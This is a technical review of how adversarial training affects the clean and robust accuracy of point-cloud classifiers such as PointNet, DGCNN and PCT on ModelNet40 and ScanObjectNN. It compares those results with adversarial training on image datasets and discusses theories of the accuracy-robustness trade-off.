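The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training is the accuracy of a network trained only on unperturbed data minus that of a network of the same design trained adversarially, both measured on the same unperturbed test objects. In most published comparisons on ModelNet40, the loss is below 2.5 percentage points, and some networks gain accuracy. On the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN, results range from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 4.8.

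Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on point clouds by much less than an attack lowers accuracy. In the 2021 experiments by Sun, Cao and colleagues, adversarial training lowered PointNet's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 by 1.0 point, and PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 lowered the trained network's accuracy by another 49.8 points.

### Clean and robust accuracy side by side

The table shows accuracy after standard training, then after adversarial training. "Mixed" means the loss also includes clean objects. The results date from 2021 (Sun, Cao and colleagues), 2022 (Li and colleagues) and April and May 2026 (Jung and colleagues, then Alonso and colleagues).

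| Source | Dataset | Network | Training attack | Test attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Cao and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointNet | PGD-7, L∞ 0.05 | PGD-200, L∞ 0.05 | 88.7 → 87.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 → 37.9 |
| Sun, Cao and colleagues | ModelNet40 | DGCNN | PGD-7, L∞ 0.05 | PGD-200, L∞ 0.05 | 91.5 → 90.6 | −0.9 | 3.2 → 62.0 |
| Sun, Cao and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PCT | PGD-7, L∞ 0.05 | PGD-200, L∞ 0.05 | 92.1 → 89.7 | −2.4 | 2.3 → 49.1 |
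| Sun, Cao and colleagues | ScanObjectNN | PointNet | PGD-7, L∞ 0.05 | PGD-200, L∞ 0.05 | 69.8 → 69.9 | +0.1 | not given → 23.7 |
| Sun, Cao and colleagues | ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | PGD-7, L∞ 0.05 | PGD-200, L∞ 0.05 | 79.3 → 74.4 | −4.9 | not given → 30.9 |
| Sun, Cao and colleagues | ScanObjectNN | PCT | PGD-7, L∞ 0.05 | PGD-200, L∞ 0.05 | 74.2 → 72.4 | −1.8 | not given → 20.5 |
| Li and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointNet | BIM-20, L∞ 0.02 | C&W-style shifting, no hard limit | 88.8 → 88.2 | −0.5 | 55.6 → 85.4 |
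| Li and colleagues | ModelNet40 | DGCNN | BIM-20, L∞ 0.02 | C&W-style shifting, no hard limit | 91.0 → 91.3 | +0.2 | 46.1 → 90.0 |
| Li and colleagues | ModelNet40 | CCN | BIM-20, L∞ 0.02 | C&W-style shifting, no hard limit | 90.9 → 90.1 | −0.8 | 57.5 → 88.8 |
| Jung and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointNet | PGD, mixed, norm and ε not given | PGD, norm and ε not given | 87.6 → 85.9 | −1.7 | 11.7 → 85.8 |
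| Jung and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | PGD, mixed, norm and ε not given | PGD, norm and ε not given | 89.1 → 88.5 | −0.6 | 48.2 → 86.8 |
| Jung and colleagues | ModelNet40 | DGCNN | PGD, mixed, norm and ε not given | PGD, norm and ε not given | 90.1 → 88.8 | −1.3 | 30.6 → 87.1 |
| Jung and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, easiest | PointNet | PGD, mixed, norm and ε not given | PGD, norm and ε not given | 80.4 → 79.3 | −1.1 | 9.6 → 78.1 |
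| Jung and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, easiest | PointNet++ | PGD, mixed, norm and ε not given | PGD, norm and ε not given | 86.5 → 85.5 | −1.0 | 28.4 → 82.1 |
| Jung and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, easiest | DGCNN | PGD, mixed, norm and ε not given | PGD, norm and ε not given | 87.4 → 87.3 | −0.1 | 23.6 → 85.9 |
| Alonso and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointNet | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 90.0 → 89.1 | −0.9 | 11.4 → 21.6 |
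| Alonso and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 91.3 → 92.0 | +0.7 | 11.6 → 19.5 |
| Alonso and colleagues | ModelNet40 | DGCNN | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 91.4 → 91.6 | +0.2 | 7.5 → 42.6 |
| Alonso and colleagues | ModelNet40 | CurveNet | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 90.3 → 90.6 | +0.3 | 63.9 → 75.6 |
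| Alonso and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointMLP | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 89.7 → 91.5 | +1.8 | 10.8 → 32.8 |
| Alonso and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, hardest | PointNet | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 67.8 → 67.9 | +0.1 | 1.5 → 3.2 |
| Alonso and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, hardest | PointNet++ | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 79.5 → 79.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
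| Alonso and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, hardest | DGCNN | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 76.8 → 75.8 | −1.0 | 0.5 → 6.2 |
| Alonso and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, hardest | CurveNet | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 76.3 → 77.1 | +0.8 | 14.6 → 27.7 |
| Alonso and colleagues | ScanObjectNN, hardest | PointMLP | PGD-20, mixed, L2 0.05 | PGD-20, L∞, ε not given | 78.9 → 83.7 | +4.8 | 0.4 → 4.4 |

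The changes are calculated from unrounded figures. Robust accuracies can be compared only within the same source and dataset, because the test attacks differ so much. Sun, Cao and colleagues don't say which version of ScanObjectNN they used, but DGCNN's 79.3% is close to the 78.1% it reached on the hardest version in the dataset's original benchmark.

The clean error rate of 0.5% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2019 isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because it covers only objects that the undefended network had classified correctly. The adversarially trained network may also have correctly classified some of the roughly 4% that the undefended network misclassified, so the net change in clean accuracy is between a loss of 0.5 points and a gain of about 3.5.

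### Where the losses are larger

DGCNN's loss of 4.9 points on ScanObjectNN is the largest in the table. Sun, Cao and colleagues also trained DGCNN against attacks that drop or add points, which lowered its clean accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2% and 77.4%, respectively. All three losses are measured from the same baseline, so an unusually good standard run would inflate all of them. Alonso and colleagues' standard DGCNN scored 76.8% on the dataset's hardest version, and measured from that score, the largest loss would be about 2.4 points.

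Pre-training recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. When Sun, Cao and colleagues pre-trained DGCNN on the 3D jigsaw without attacks and then fine-tuned it adversarially, clean accuracy on ScanObjectNN reached 79.0%. Robust accuracy also rose, from 30.9% to 33.8% under PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05. Much of the original loss was therefore avoidable. A fair estimate of the remaining loss would require comparison with a network given the same pre-training and standard fine-tuning, which might score above 79.3%.

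In part segmentation, adversarial training reduced PointNet's clean performance more than that of DGCNN or PCT, although PointNet lost no clean accuracy on ScanObjectNN. With the same L∞ budget of 0.05, the overlap between predicted and true parts on clean objects fell from 83.2% to 79.2% for PointNet, from 84.2% to 82.9% for DGCNN and from 84.2% to 82.6% for PCT. Part labels depend on exact positions near the boundary between two parts, and PointNet has less local information to use when an attack shifts those positions, which may explain the difference.

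### Why results for PointNet conflict

Three published results for an adversarially trained PointNet with max pooling look as if they should agree. Each comes from ModelNet40 with 1,024 points, PGD-7 training and PGD-200 testing, both at an L∞ budget of 0.05. Yet robust accuracy ranges from 16.1% to 37.9% and clean accuracy from 80.5% to 87.7%. The training recipes differ:

| | Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020 | Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021, default | Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021, adapted |
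|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.5% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 16.1% | 33.6% | 37.9% |
| T-Nets | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Dropout | Removed | No change described | No change described |
| Augmentation | PointNet's, with random rotation | DGCNN's, such as jitter and small shifts | DGCNN's, such as jitter and small shifts |
| Training step size | 0.0071 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | PointNet's default decay | PointNet's default decay | Three tenfold drops |

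The two 2021 results differ only in the T-Nets and the learning-rate schedule, which together account for 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.3 points of robust accuracy.

The gap between the 2020 and 2021 results is harder to explain. The 2020 network and the adapted 2021 one both lack T-Nets, but the later one is 7.2 points more accurate on clean objects and 21.8 points more accurate under attack. The schedule can explain only a little of this, since on DGCNN it added 3.3 points of robust accuracy and left clean accuracy unchanged. A larger step strengthens the training attack, which should help robust accuracy but is unlikely to raise clean accuracy by several points. Rotation and dropout are therefore the main candidates for the gap in clean accuracy.

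In standard training, rotation alone reduces a PointNet's clean accuracy only slightly. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* trained a PointNet with random rotations about the vertical axis and no T-Nets, and the model still classified 86.1% of clean objects correctly with only 256 points. If rotation explains the 80.5%, the difficulty must come from learning to handle rotations and L∞ shifts of 0.05 at the same time. Sun, Koenig and colleagues saw robust accuracy rise when they removed rotation, which fits this explanation.

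Object scaling could also contribute. If the 2020 study scaled objects to fit a sphere, as PointNet normally does, rather than a cube, as the 2021 study did, the same ε was larger relative to the object, which would lower both accuracies.

The gap also appears on ModelNet10. The best PointNet of 2020, with DeepSym pooling and PGD-1 training, had 88.5% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy. The adapted PointNet of 2021, with max pooling and PGD-7 training, had 96.6% clean accuracy and 79.7% robust accuracy. Both robust accuracies were measured with PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05.

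The 80.5% is therefore a poor measure of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Sun, Koenig and colleagues give no standard-training result for the same stripped-down network. The closest figure is the 88.3% of the publicly released PointNet that they attacked in their tests of DUP-Net, but the gap between the two figures also reflects differences in network design.

Other papers also report conflicting figures. Huang, An and colleagues report 82.5% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy for a PointNet with supervised adversarial training, tested with a seven-step attack at an L∞ budget of 0.01. Jung and colleagues report 85.8% accuracy under PGD but don't state the budget. That is only 0.1 points below the same network's clean accuracy, so their attack must be far weaker against that network than PGD-200 at 0.05 is against the PointNets of 2020 and 2021.

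### Which changes are larger than chance

The main table doesn't include the spread over random seeds for any clean accuracy, but two sets of nearly identical networks give a rough idea of how large it might be.

Li and colleagues trained six versions of their network CCN that differ only in the width of one filter. Clean accuracy on ModelNet40 ranged from 92.05% to 92.74%, with no clear trend. The pre-trained networks of Sun, Cao and colleagues include 12 pairs per dataset in which the two networks differ only in the number of rotation angles or jigsaw pieces. Clean accuracy within a pair differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on ModelNet40 but by up to 2.8 on ScanObjectNN.

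The limited number of test objects adds uncertainty of its own. If two networks classify the same N objects, and exactly one of the two is right on d of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about:

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{N}$$

The papers do not report d, but if the two networks differed in this way on 5% of ModelNet40's 2,468 test objects, d would be 123 and the standard error 0.45 points, giving a 95% margin of about 0.9 points.

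On this evidence, changes of less than about 0.7 points on ModelNet40 and 3 points on ScanObjectNN could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 ModelNet40 changes in the main table, seven losses and one gain, PointMLP's, exceed 0.75 points. The gains for DGCNN and CurveNet there are too small to be evidence that adversarial training helps them. On ScanObjectNN, only DGCNN's loss of 4.9 points and PointMLP's gain of 4.8 stand out.

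Clean accuracy fell in all six of Jung and colleagues' comparisons. The changes were small, but their consistent direction makes them more convincing. If rises and falls were equally likely and the runs were independent, the chance of six falls would be 1 in 64.

### A small training budget

Small perturbations leave the training objects almost unchanged, so adversarial training with a small budget should reduce clean accuracy less. Two studies give some support for this. In one, training with an L∞ budget of 0.02 lowered PointNet's clean accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and raised DGCNN's by 0.2. In the other, a budget of 0.05 lowered them by 1.0 and 0.9. But the studies also used different attacks and training settings, and the differences in accuracy are close to the noise.

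Alonso and colleagues probably trained with the smallest perturbations, since their L2 bound seems to apply to the whole cloud. Their networks' clean accuracy on ModelNet40, excluding PointMLP, changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, as expected if the perturbations were that small.

However, a small ε doesn't guarantee a small drop in clean accuracy. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* compares several ways of training PointNet at an L∞ budget of 0.01. One is adversarial training with one-step FGSM. Another, provable training, bounds each layer's outputs, as a verifier does, and trains the network on the worst case within those bounds.

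| Pooling | Points | Standard training | Adversarial training | Provable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 64 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 77.6% |
| Max | 256 | 86.1% | 85.6% | 79.1% |
| Average | 64 | 81.9% | 80.1% | 72.7% |
| Average | 256 | 84.0% | 80.7% | 72.6% |

On ModelNet40, with max pooling and 256 points, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points and provable training lowered it by 7.0 points with the same budget. Provable training uses bounds that include values no real perturbation can produce, so it prepares the network for more than the budget allows. After provable training, the verifier could certify 84.7% of the correctly classified objects it tested, compared with 3.2% after adversarial training. The loss in clean accuracy therefore depends on how strictly training enforces the budget as well as on ε.

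Published results don't include a sweep over the training budget with everything else fixed. Sun, Koenig and colleagues varied ε only in testing, on networks trained at ε = 0.05. The drop in clean accuracy must become large at some training budget, because an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attack make all objects identical, which would leave a network trained only on perturbed objects with nothing to learn from. Where between 0.05 and 1 the drop begins to grow is unknown from published results.

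### Clean objects in the loss

A mixed loss directly rewards the network for classifying clean objects correctly. The drop in clean accuracy can be small without one, since Sun, Cao and colleagues trained only on perturbed objects and accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points on ModelNet40. Jung and colleagues included clean objects, and accuracy on the same dataset still fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. It is less clear whether Li and colleagues used a mixed loss, but they describe adversarial training as adding perturbed objects to the training set, which suggests that they did.

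The most direct test of adding clean data to training used a different defence, a purification module that cleans the input of a fixed classifier. Jung and colleagues trained the module with and without clean objects. Including them raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.6% on ModelNet40 and from 79.0% to 80.6% on ScanObjectNN. Average accuracy under their attacks also rose, by 0.2 and 0.5 points respectively. A classifier that must learn to classify both clean and adversarial objects with the same weights may behave differently.

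Other experiments vary the weight or share of adversarial data in training. Huang, An and colleagues tested their contrastive method with an L∞ budget of 0.01 and found that giving the adversarial term more weight raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Li and colleagues varied the threshold that determines whether their program trains on adversarial objects or on blends of two objects. PointNet's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 was 88.6% at the highest threshold, which selects adversarial batches most often, and between 89.2% and 89.7% at the three lower ones. The blends may have caused the higher accuracy at those lower thresholds, because training on clean and blended objects without any attack gave 90.8%.

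To isolate the effect of clean data, one would train the same classifier with the same attack and budget and vary only the weight of the clean loss, for instance using 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Alonso and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 throughout.

### A regularising effect

Regularisation is any change to training that makes a network less likely to memorise accidental details of the training objects. Adversarial training may have this effect because it gives the network a new version of each object in every epoch. This could offset some of the loss in clean accuracy, or even raise clean accuracy overall, especially when training objects are scarce.

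The best evidence comes from a control experiment in which Alonso and colleagues trained the same five networks without adversarial examples, but penalised predictions that changed when an object was slightly rotated and jittered. PointMLP's clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.1% on ModelNet40 and from 78.9% to 83.1% on ScanObjectNN, almost as much as with adversarial training. The penalty changed clean accuracy in the same direction as adversarial training in eight of the ten combinations of network and dataset.

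PointMLP gained from the penalty without becoming more resistant to L∞ attacks. Under PGD-20 on ModelNet40, its accuracy was 4.6% with the penalty and 10.8% with standard training. Both networks faced the same L∞ budget, but its size was not stated.

PointMLP may also have gained so much because its baseline was weak. After standard training, PointMLP scored slightly below the much simpler PointNet on ModelNet40. Adversarial training brought it level with DGCNN. If the baseline's regularisation had been better tuned, adversarial training might have added little.

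A poorly regularised baseline makes the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is, which matters for the whole table. In Li and colleagues' experiments, blending objects without any attack raised PointNet's clean accuracy from 88.8% to 90.8%, DGCNN's from 91.0% to 91.9% and CCN's from 90.9% to 92.3%. Compared with these stronger baselines, adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points for PointNet, 0.6 for DGCNN and 2.2 for CCN. Adding the same blends to adversarial training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

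If regularisation explains the small loss of clean accuracy, adversarial training should do relatively better on smaller datasets. ScanObjectNN has less than a quarter as many distinct objects as ModelNet40, but the results are mixed. In Alonso and colleagues' tests, PointNet, CurveNet and PointMLP did relatively better on ScanObjectNN, while PointNet++ and DGCNN did worse. Sun, Cao and colleagues' DGCNN also did much worse there. The datasets differ in more than size, so a better test would train on a tenth, a quarter and half of ModelNet40.

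Another control would replace each adversarial shift with a random shift of the same length and keep the loss unchanged. If clean accuracy rose as much, the gain would come from varied training data rather than the attack. Alonso and colleagues' penalty is close to this control, but it also rotates objects and uses a different loss.

The sweeps over training budgets and clean-loss weights could share the same runs. Four budgets, three weights and five seeds make 60 runs. With PGD-7, each run needs eight or nine times as many passes through the network as standard training, so the whole experiment would take about as much computation as 500 standard training runs. That is realistic for a network as small as PointNet.

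## How the results differ from those on images

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by one or two percentage points on ModelNet40, less than the several points usually lost on images. The robust accuracies in the two fields are often similar, but they come from different budgets, attacks and datasets.

### The image record

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues set the baseline for images by adversarially training a wide residual network, a convolutional network with many features per layer, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after standard training, and its robust accuracy under PGD-20 at the same budget was 45.8%.

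Most later figures come from AutoAttack, a stricter test than PGD-20. It runs its gradient-based attacks for 100 steps each and Square Attack for up to 5,000 queries per image.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into the clean error and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

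$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the class probabilities for the perturbed image are from those for the clean one. The true label appears only in the clean term, so the KL term is small whenever the two sets of probabilities are close, whether or not the prediction is correct.

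Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the true one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the perturbed image. The clean term is 0.22 and the KL term 0.19, so with β = 6 the loss is 1.38. A network that gives 0.5 on both images has a loss of 0.69. A large β can therefore favour less confident but more consistent predictions, which helps explain why clean accuracy falls. With β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.1% under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 0.031, practically the same as 8/255.

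A larger β doesn't always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied β for a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 93.1%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 71.2% to 70.7%.

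### More data and larger networks

Most of the progress since TRADES has come from additional training images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 photographs labelled by a standard classifier. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) instead used up to 50 million generated images.

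In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), a wide residual network trained without generated data had 84.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A similar network reached 91.1% and 63.4% with one million generated images, and 92.4% and 67.3% with 20 million. The runs with more images also lasted longer, so the extra data doesn't account for the whole gain.

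Wu and colleagues varied only the share of generated images between training runs, which makes their comparison cleaner. With real images alone, their transformer had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under PGD-40 at 8/255. When 90% of the images were generated, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Transformers need a lot of data, so a convolutional network would probably gain less.

The internal features of diffusion models can also help. Huang, Chen and Lin trained a classifier to make its features for an attacked image resemble those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same image. This required no generated images and raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 55.3% to 57.7%.

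Larger networks make better use of large datasets. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) made training on about a billion captioned web images practical by starting with small images and two-step attacks, then finishing with full-size images and three-step attacks. Replacing ImageNet with a dataset ten times larger, with the same network and length of training, raised clean accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8% and accuracy under PGD-20 at an L∞ budget of 4/255 from 54.7% to 56.1%. The largest network in the paper has a billion weights.

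The table gives milestones and the best results found as of late 2026. All budgets are L∞.

| Source | Dataset and budget | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD-20 |
| TRADES, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% | AutoAttack |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% | AutoAttack |
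| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Generated images | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | None | 78.8% | 62.1% | AutoAttack |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | About 1.3 billion from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% | AutoAttack |

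MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its features around their average. It ranks first on both RobustBench leaderboards in Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 analysis of 186 robust image classifiers. The ImageNet result by Wang, Li and colleagues is higher but isn't the top entry in that analysis.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not have much room left to improve. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from computation and data, and these predictions level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label.

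### The clean accuracy lost in each field

RobustBench reports the clean accuracy of robust networks but not the accuracy of the same networks after standard training, so Bunzel took the missing values from published results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks are on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best standard classifier, but only 7.6 points less accurate than standard networks of the same or a related design.

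The point cloud studies compare identical designs, so the table includes only image networks for which Bunzel found a standard result for exactly the same design. The point cloud rows show the PointNet, DGCNN and PCT models that Sun, Cao and colleagues trained in 2021.

| Dataset | Training budget | Networks | Mean change in clean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points | −15.8 to −2.2 |
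| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −20.5 to +0.4 |
| ModelNet40 | L∞ 0.05 | 3 | −1.4 points | −2.4 to −0.9 |
| ScanObjectNN | L∞ 0.05 | 3 | −2.2 points | −4.9 to +0.1 |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more for each of the 41 CIFAR-10 networks than for PointNet or DGCNN on ModelNet40. It also multiplied the clean error of Mądry and colleagues' network by 2.6, from 4.8% to 12.7%, but PointNet's clean error on ModelNet40 by only 1.1, from 11.3% to 12.3%.

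But the image averages cover methods from 2018 to 2024, and newer methods lose less accuracy. The wide residual network that reached 92.4% with 20 million generated images scores about 96.0% after standard training, a loss of 3.6 points, which is within the range for ScanObjectNN. This figure may understate the loss, because the standard network wasn't trained on the generated images, which might have improved its accuracy too.

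Results on ImageNet also depend on the model's design. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that adversarial training lowered its transformers' standard accuracy by about 10%, from starting values between 80.4% and 82.7%.

### Why robust accuracies cannot be ranked across the fields

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget, and no conversion exists between a change in colour and a movement in space. Budgets of 0.05 for point clouds and 8/255 for images cover a similar share of the input range, but this doesn't make them equivalent. Even for a single image network, accuracy varies with the budget. The network trained with 20 million generated images keeps 88.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 2/255, 67.3% at 8/255 and 70.3% at an L2 budget of 0.5. DGCNN's 62.0% on ModelNet40, measured with PGD-200 at an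 L∞ budget of 0.05, could represent more or less robustness than any of these results.

Robust accuracy also depends on the number and similarity of the classes. At a budget of 8/255, the networks in Bunzel's analysis averaged 53.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100. Likewise, PointNet's robust accuracy under PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 was 79.7% on ModelNet10 and 37.9% on ModelNet40.

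The tests also differ in strength. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack and PGD-200 does not, which matters because black-box attacks exposed DGCNN's weakness. Bartoldson and colleagues provide a human benchmark for the image budget, but nobody has measured how often people can still name an object after its points shift by 0.05.

The change in clean accuracy is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the test attack. It still depends on the training budget, so the smaller drop in accuracy on ModelNet40 could mean that 0.05 is an easier budget for shapes than 8/255 is for photographs. Published results don't test this possibility, so it remains an alternative to all the explanations below.

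### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known theory of the trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature usually matches it, and d others are only slightly related to it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

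When p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' average matches it 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore relies on the weak features.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, about 0.11, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.11 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses this feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

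Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have both advantages. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then at this budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The bound follows from the cases in which the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree. On clean data, they disagree in 5% of examples, and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, they disagree in 95% of examples, and the reliable feature is right. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

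If the model applies to ModelNet40, adversarial training may lower clean accuracy only slightly because the reliable features of a shape are almost as informative as all its features together. This is a conjecture, and the robust accuracies are evidence against it. In the model, a classifier that ignores the weak features is equally accurate on clean and attacked data, but adversarially trained PointNet scored 87.7% on clean objects and 37.9% under PGD-200 at 0.05. If reliable features sufficient for 87.7% exist, adversarial training hasn't made the network rely on them.

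Input size cannot explain the difference between the fields either, because a CIFAR-10 image has as many values as a cloud of 1,024 points.

A more recent theory, from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), attributes the trade-off to the network's last layer. The paper compares the usual fully connected layer, which multiplies features by weights, with one that measures how far the features are from each class's average. The usual layer reacts more strongly to small changes in the features. This helps it separate similar classes but also makes it easier to attack. PointNet and DGCNN also end in fully connected layers, so the theory predicts a trade-off for both images and shapes and gives no reason for it to be smaller on shapes.

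### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in image data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured the L∞ distance between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was about 0.21, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031.

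If all examples of different classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest example has perfect clean and robust accuracy on those examples. This is because an attacker who moves an image by ε leaves it at least ε from every image of another class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods, which don't produce smooth enough functions or don't generalise well enough to new images.

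Their measurement is weaker evidence against Tsipras and colleagues than it seems. In the Tsipras model with 3,072 weak features, two random draws from opposite classes typically differ by about 5 in at least one of those features, far more than the budget of 0.11. The draws would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is proven in that model. In high dimensions, a finite set of examples is nearly always well separated, so this separation reveals little about unseen examples.

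Nobody appears to have measured class separation for point clouds, so using it to explain the small loss on ModelNet40 is conjecture. Repeating the image measurement on sampled clouds would have the same flaw in a more obvious form. Given two samples of 1,024 points from a unit sphere, about one point in seven in one sample has no counterpart in the other within 0.087, the farthest an L∞ budget of 0.05 lets a point move. Two samples of the same sphere are therefore further apart than the budget allows, even with the best matching of points.

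Comparing the surfaces of the CAD models would be more informative. Some classes would probably be very close. Liu and colleagues chose their 16 classes because others in ModelNet40, such as chairs and stools, are hard even for people to tell apart.

### Shape without texture

Photographs contain fine patterns that predict the class but change under tiny perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly towards a randomly chosen class and labelled it as that class. Nearly all the labels were wrong to a person. A network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations carried useful information.

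Adversarial training makes image networks rely less on texture, which lowers their accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy drops less for point clouds, which might be because a cloud containing only coordinates has no texture.

Point clouds do have weak features of their own, however. Alonso and colleagues name sampling density and viewpoint, which a network can use for prediction although neither changes the object's shape. The surface-bound attack by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence about density, because it slides points along the object and leaves the shape almost intact. With ten steps and a whole-cloud L2 budget of 1, it fooled PointNet++ on 24.5% of the ModelNet40 objects that the network had classified correctly, nearly as often as it fooled PointNet.

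Density may matter less for CAD models than for scans. Programs sample points from CAD models in the same way for every class, while the holes and missing parts in scans can be typical of certain objects. DGCNN lost more on ScanObjectNN, which would fit this idea, but PointNet lost nothing there. The texture explanation is still a conjecture, which could be tested by repeating the relabelling experiment on point clouds. If a network trained on relabelled clouds learned little about ordinary ones, that would mean shapes have fewer useful weak features than photographs.

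### Small and nearly saturated datasets

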